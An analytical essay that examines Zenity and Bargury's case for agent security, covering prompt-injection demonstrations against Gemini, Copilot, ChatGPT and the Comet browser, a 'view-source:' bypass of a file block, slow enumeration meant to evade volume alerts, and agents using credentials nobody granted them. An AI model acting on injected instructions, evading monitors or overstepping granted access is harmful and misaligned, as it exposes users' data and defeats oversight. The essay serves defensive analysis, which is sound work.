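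This reply answers the objection well for actions a company can rule out in advance, but it is weaker when the task requires a permission the agent could misuse. For example, an agent that must issue some refunds can issue the wrong ones. The Cloud Security Alliance also overstates the case when it writes that the damage from a redirected agent is "bounded entirely" by what its identity can reach. The Gemini attack worked by giving the user false bank details, which required no special access.

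### Watching what agents do

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that permissions allow. Bargury recommends it, and the notes to his July 2025 podcast mention logs, records of the model's reasoning and tracing the cause of a failure. Zenity makes a larger claim for monitoring than he does. One of its posts describes a personnel agent with read access to the employee database. After a prompt injection, the agent looks up employees outside its assigned work, one at a time and slowly enough to avoid volume-based alerts. Least privilege alone does not stop the agent because it breaks no access rule.

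Zenity proposes "least agency", which means limiting which actions an agent may take by itself, in what order and under what conditions. The example supports the need for something like this, although in some cases a company could get the same result by giving the agent access only to the employees involved in its assigned work. It is also unclear how well anyone can put least agency into practice. "We don't know how to govern agency," Zenity's Ben Hanson said at Black Hat in August 2026, according to SC Media.

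Useful monitoring needs records that do not come from the model, because an attacker who controls the model's actions may also control how it describes them. Silverlock calls for the software around the agent to record whether the agent read, changed or deleted data, how much, and for whom. These records would still have gaps where traffic is encrypted or activity happens outside that software.

In the support example, a burst of 500 messages would be easy to notice, but one forged case would look like ordinary work. Monitoring can also be too slow, since it prevents a theft only if it can block the action before it happens. Zenity describes an attack its researchers carried out on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which hidden text in a calendar invitation led the browser to steal files from the user's computer. In one run, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and in another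 it gave no warning.

Silverlock would reserve employee approval for the few decisions that deserve attention. If a company required it for every action, he expects people would start clicking "approve" without reading. He compares this to the way Windows used to prompt users to confirm almost everything.

### Hard boundaries

Bargury prefers limits that software enforces regardless of what the model outputs. He argued for them in *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, an essay he published on his blog on 19 July 2025 and Zenity Labs later reposted. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT its own web browser, and the security industry was mostly relying on guardrails, the filters, training and instructions intended to stop a model from obeying hostile text.

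He compares the problem to database injection, a common attack on websites in the 1990s. A website might insert a visitor's input directly into a database command, so if the visitor typed part of a command instead of a name, the database could run it. As with prompt injection, data ended up acting as an instruction.

Engineers learned to trace data through the program. They called visitors' input a "source", the database query a "sink", and a function that neutralises special characters a "sanitizer". A tool could then search the code for any path from source to sink that skipped the sanitizer. For some systems, engineers can now prove that no such path exists, and popular programming libraries include the protection automatically. Bargury considers database injection solved as a technical problem, though companies still have to apply the solution. He calls this kind of protection a *hard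 boundary*. It fails only if the software has a bug. Building it requires full knowledge of the system, so it works best inside one vendor's products.

Nobody can trace data through a language model this way. A company can see that an agent opened a document and then searched the web, but not whether the search included text from the document or whether the document told the agent to search. Developers therefore train the model to resist such instructions, tell it to ignore them, or use another model to remove them from incoming text. Bargury calls these measures *soft boundaries*. He argues that because they rely on statistical patterns, "there will always be a counter-example", some wording that the model misjudges. He writes that "a bypass isn't a bug" because the system is working as designed.

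The essay does not prove that a counterexample must always exist, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded messages has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Research by Nasr and colleagues also supports Bargury here. Human attackers got past all 12 defences tested, according to the security company Sophos.

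Bargury thinks soft boundaries are useful. He shows ChatGPT refusing to save a false memory he had tried to plant through a Google Drive document. Yet in *Pwn the Enterprise*, the demonstrations he published three weeks later, his team did plant memories in ChatGPT. He also acknowledges the best counterargument, that a sufficiently capable model might enforce a soft boundary perfectly. He recalls a speaker at an OpenAI conference two months earlier saying that the company's research might solve prompt injection completely, and advising people not to deploy agents that could do real harm.

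His examples of hard boundaries in real products have had mixed fortunes:

- **Salesforce Einstein** displayed the customer records it found without letting the model read them, so instructions hidden in a record could not reach it. The August demonstrations nevertheless hijacked Einstein for customers who had turned on an extra action from Salesforce's library.
- **ChatGPT** checked image addresses before loading them, to stop the agent from putting stolen data in an address. The August attack still got access keys out through an invisible image.
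- **Microsoft Copilot** did not display images of this kind at all when Bargury wrote.
- **Limits on browsing** had mostly disappeared already. Bargury noted that Anthropic had once been reluctant to let Claude browse the web and that OpenAI had kept its browsing agent separate from ChatGPT. By August 2026 both companies offered browsers or browser extensions that an agent operates, and Zenity demonstrated attacks on both.

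Bargury expected bypasses, and added "until someone finds a bypass" to each of the first three examples. In a more recent case, after Zenity reported the file theft, Perplexity changed the code of its Comet browser so that the agent could not open files on the user's computer, regardless of the model's output. In January 2026, Zenity found that adding "view-source:" to the front of a file's address got around the block, and Perplexity fixed it the same day. Bargury had said that hard boundaries fail in this way, through specific bugs that programmers can repair.

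Bargury admits that hard boundaries "nerf the agent", and compares imposing them to a surgeon removing a whole organ out of caution. For example, an agent that can't open local files can't help users work with them. He thought vendors were removing these limits one by one because they compete to offer more capable agents.

Bargury does not discuss identity governance in the essay. He writes that strict control of data flow was "the only thing" that had prevented Zenity's red team, the researchers who attack products to test them, from achieving zero-click attacks. In 2024, for example, the team found that a document Copilot retrieved could cause it to search the web. Bargury says Microsoft could have given the retrieval to an agent that could not search the web. A separate account or a short-lived token would not have prevented the problem, because Copilot was allowed both to retrieve documents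 and to search the web. Bargury's claim about data flow rests on one team's experience, and he does not say how many attacks such controls stopped. His advice is also mainly for whoever builds the agent. A company that buys Copilot cannot redesign it, but it can restrict what Copilot can read.

Bargury ends by promising a simple solution, then breaks off partway through the next sentence, apparently as a joke. He has held the same position since. The abstract Zenity published for his August 2026 talk on browsers promises to explain "why code-enforced boundaries beat model training every time".

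Silverlock's proposal combines this approach with identity controls. In his example, an agent collects a nightly report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its credential lasts ten minutes and covers only those tasks and, for exceptions, a support request to the processor. When the report arrives, the software around the agent closes the agent's connections to the processor and its support desk before the model can read the report. One ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries to obey, but the software blocks the request. The agent also can't hide the data in its summary, which has room only for a status and totals.

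In Silverlock's design, an attacker who fools the model still gets nothing. However, he gives no results from attacks on the design, and he notes that data could still leak through a compromised destination, a summary format that allows too much, or a connection the software does not control.

He also says that nobody has a complete solution for agents that several people share. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If their agent answers Bob using figures it read for Alice, it reveals them to him. If it uses only what both are allowed to see, it cannot help Alice with revenue.

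## How the argument relates to what Zenity sells

Hard boundaries are mostly a job for the companies that build agents, whereas Zenity sells to the companies that use agents. Zenity began in 2021 with a product for a different kind of software, and its products have changed along with Bargury's warnings.

### From low-code applications to agents

Zenity launched publicly in November 2021 with $5 million from investors and a platform for governing low-code and no-code applications, according to CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021). The company told VentureBeat that no other product did the same job across different platforms. App Developer Magazine's *Low code platform Zenity lands $5M in funding* described reviewing an application's logic, security settings, permissions and data flows. Such a review might well have found Jane's shared database connection.

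Zenity still presented itself as a security company for low-code development when it raised another $16.5 million in September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli security governance platform startup Zenity raises $16.5M* (2023). The next round, $38 million in October 2024, came two months after Bargury's team attacked Microsoft's Copilot on stage. Intel Capital's announcement, *Zenity Raises $38M Series B Funding Round to Secure Agentic AI*, mentions agents in its headline, but the company description at the bottom still reads "enterprise Copilots and Low-Code development". It also calls the product "agent-less", using "agent" in the older sense of a monitoring program installed on each computer. A later profile by M12, Microsoft's venture fund and a Zenity investor, describes a product that controls what AI agents access, what they do and which tools they use.

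Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, describes all this as one problem. He told Pulse 2.0 that at Microsoft he and Bargury saw business users building poorly configured applications and bots with access to sensitive data. He said the technology "has now evolved into Agentic AI".

Copilot Studio belongs to the same family of Microsoft products as the low-code platform Bargury attacked in 2023, and makers can still lend an agent their own login. But at each stage, Zenity had a product for the problem he described. When he wrote his 2022 columns, there wasn't much of a market for agent security, so he is unlikely to have been trying to sell that. But Zenity was already selling governance for low-code applications, and his columns supported the case for buying it.

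An outsider can direct an agent with a message, which was not possible with Jane's application, so Zenity had a reason to change its product as well as the label.

### The product beside the argument

*F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Zenity's current product in enough detail to compare it with Bargury's argument.

| What Bargury warns about | What Zenity's product does |
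|---|---|
| Security staff do not know which programs are working under employees' logins | finds the AI agents in a company's network and maps them |
| The damage depends on what an agent can reach | records each agent's configuration, its tools and the data it processes |
| Agents often have more access than their task needs | flags excessive permissions, such as the right to change a database the agent only has to read |
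| A hijacked agent uses valid access, so its actions look normal | checks each action against the customer's rules, then blocks the action or shuts down the agent |
| Logs point to a person when a program was responsible | records the reasoning that led to a breach of the rules, and the application and user session that started the agent |

The match is close. Amy would have wanted the last of these functions when the database blamed Jane.

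The way the product decides what to block fits Bargury's views less well. Administrators describe unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. A rule that forbids an agent to write to a particular database is a hard boundary if ordinary software enforces it. Zenity also advertises "intent-based detection", which examines an agent's tool calls, memory and use of data for signs that the agent is doing something its owner did not intend. Otto reports that F5 plans to use records of network traffic to train the models behind this detection.

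A trained model that classifies behaviour as normal or abnormal is a soft boundary by Bargury's definition, so some attacks will pass as normal. It may still be harder to fool than a filter for incoming email, because it can use the agent's actions as well as the attacker's words. But Zenity centres its marketing on intent, and Bargury's 2025 essay gives customers a reason not to rely on intent detection alone.

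Zenity can block an action only where the agent's platform lets it. F5's Kunal Anand wrote that Zenity can enforce rules "to the extent of its integrations", and Otto notes that agents rarely stay on one platform. F5 has its own reason to point this out, because it sells equipment and software that can block requests in network traffic. Anand wrote that with both companies' products, an agent could still read a calendar invite containing a hidden instruction and do its job while the instruction was blocked. Bargury's objection to filters applies if the products have to recognise the instruction in the text, so the claim is easier to believe if they instead stop the forbidden request that follows.

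### Partly an identity problem

In August 2026, Zenity's home page listed how other security companies explain the danger of agents. Data security companies call it a data problem, identity companies call it an identity problem, and companies that protect laptops or networks have their own versions. "All of them are partially right," Zenity wrote, but it said none covers the whole problem. The page is company marketing, not a statement by Bargury, but it is consistent with his argument.

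Identity management determines whether an account may read the customer file. In Sharbat's replica, the account had permission, and the records went to a stranger. Zenity says it considers both "context", meaning whom the agent is acting for, what it touches and how its plan unfolds, and "intent", meaning why it is acting. When F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, announced the purchase of Zenity, he said, "Having permission is not the same as having the right intent," according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026).

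The distinction is sound, but these products overlap more than Zenity's list suggests. Okta's identity product also records the person and the agent behind an action. The data-security company Cyera is buying Oasis Security, which manages non-human identities, for $1 billion. Zenity says its own platform spans "discovery, policy, identity, and runtime defense".

Zenity's products overlap most with those of identity companies and Microsoft in discovery, which industry analysts say customers usually buy first. An identity company can list the accounts that agents use, and Microsoft already lists many of the agents built with its own tools. A customer who buys an inventory from Zenity may therefore only want to know how many agents there are, and has not necessarily accepted the argument about intent.

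Companies that sell protection against insiders use the comparison differently again. For DTEX, the insider is the employee who instructs the agent. In June 2026, before it agreed to buy Zenity, F5 wrote that AI systems have more access than "even the most over-privileged human users". Each company stresses the part of the comparison its product addresses. An identity company focuses mainly on the agent's access, DTEX on the employee's behaviour, and Bargury on the outsider's message.

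Zenity's home page divides the danger into three kinds:

- **External:** an attacker manipulates the agent, as in Bargury's demonstrations.
- **Internal:** somebody gives the agent access it should not have, for example by sharing a file too widely. Jane's application had a similar problem.
- **Autonomous:** the agent finds a credential nobody gave it and uses it to get past an obstacle.

"Internal" here means a careless colleague, and the list has no separate category for an employee who deliberately uses an agent to steal. DTEX starts with that employee. A company worried mainly about dishonest staff could agree with everything Bargury says about hijacking and still buy something else first.

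Zenity has wanted a category of its own for a long time. In *Securing Citizen Development*, Brett interviewed Kliger about creating one around "citizen developers", employees who build software without being programmers. By 2026 the company's blog had several posts celebrating its position in the market, including Kliger's "The Vendor to Beat, Built Before the Category Had a Name". To establish a new category, a company has to persuade customers that the old ones leave a gap. Sharbat's replica shows that there is one. Zenity is least neutral on how much of the danger falls into that gap and whether it calls for a separate product.

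### The funding round and the sale to F5

On 3 August 2026 Zenity announced that it had raised $125 million in a round led by the investment firm Norwest, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026). Globes put Zenity's value in that round at $500 million. On 3 December F5 announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. F5 will pay with its own cash and a loan of up to $500 million, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an AI-written summary of F5's filings with the US financial regulator. The purchase needs regulatory approval, and F5 plans to complete it by April 2027.

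Globes gave the price as $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 shares. That figure and F5's $700 million probably count different things. Faisal (2026) points out in *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* that F5's figure leaves out additional shares meant to persuade Zenity's employees to stay, which could account for the $150 million.

That would leave a difference of $50 million in cash. F5 set its price on a "cash-free, debt-free basis", according to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), so the price excludes the money in Zenity's bank accounts. Buyers usually pay extra for that money, and Zenity had just raised $125 million. Such a payment would explain the difference, but this is an inference from the published terms.

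Either price is high for the business Zenity does now. Deutscher reports that F5 expects Zenity to add about $20 million to its revenue in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Even if that covers only six months, $700 million is more than 17 times a year's revenue. F5 also lowered its profit forecast because of the investment it will have to make. It is betting that many more companies will come to see agents as a danger that needs its own product. Bargury has been telling companies this, and as a founder of Zenity he has a direct financial interest in their agreeing.

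### How far the interest weakens the argument

The demonstrations are the most reliable part of Bargury's argument because other people could check them. Microsoft accepted that the Copilot Studio flaw was critical, although it had reason to play the problem down. Google and Salesforce, however, disputed Zenity's claim that they would leave flaws unfixed. Zenity also had no part in the attack on Cline, so Bargury's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that outsiders can hijack agents.

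Zenity's demonstrations cannot show how common such attacks are or how many companies are exposed, because Zenity chooses which products to attack and mostly publishes the attacks that work. The demonstrations are also publicity for the company, which lists AgentFlayer on its own timeline as a milestone of 2025, along with two conferences it hosted and two industry awards. That does not make the findings false, but Zenity gains more from a dramatic result than a dull one, which may help explain why it called a test database a company's "entire CRM".

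The demonstrations also do not show that Zenity's product would have stopped the attacks, because they test other companies' agents. To find out how well the product protects customers, a tester, ideally one Zenity did not pay, would have to run similar attacks with it switched on and count how many got through and how often it blocked legitimate work.

The customer results on Zenity's home page are weak evidence that its product prevents attacks. A large consulting firm reports a 90% reduction in "security violations", and a large financial company an 80% reduction in risk across more than 150,000 "resources". Zenity does not name these customers or explain how they measured the change. A violation presumably means that an agent or its settings broke one of the customer's rules. Fixing 90% of those could be worthwhile, but it is not the same as preventing 90% of attacks, and the percentage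 depends on how many rules the customer started with.

Two other figures on the page are more relevant to Bargury's original complaint. At a large pharmaceutical company, 82% of the people building agents and applications were not professional developers, and they had shared 2,000 agents and applications with the whole organisation. If those numbers are right, many people there were in Jane's position. But both figures come from one unnamed customer that had already chosen to buy Zenity's product.

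Zenity also emphasizes praise from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases. In April 2026, Gartner called Zenity "the company to beat" in AI agent governance. In the passage Zenity quotes in its funding announcement, published by Intel Capital, Gartner cites the product's design, its "intent-aware detection" and continued interest from customers. This is useful evidence that Zenity leads a new market, but weaker evidence that the product stops attacks, because the quoted passage includes no test results.

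OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications supports Bargury's argument, but it is not fully independent of Zenity. The list includes identity and privilege abuse, which covers much of what he has described since 2022. Zenity Labs co-leads the list, according to Otto, and Bargury led OWASP's earlier one on low-code software. Zenity also advertises that its product detects threats "mapped to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS", two catalogues it helped to write. Other specialists work on the OWASP list too, and one company could not easily fill it with imaginary risks. The list shows that Bargury's concerns are respectable in his field, but not that outsiders reached the same view independently.

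Microsoft and Glean are more credible sources on this problem than Zenity because they would rather not have it and don't gain a sale by acknowledging it. Microsoft warns people who build agents about letting the agents use their login, and Glean concedes Bargury's point about distinguishing agents from users.
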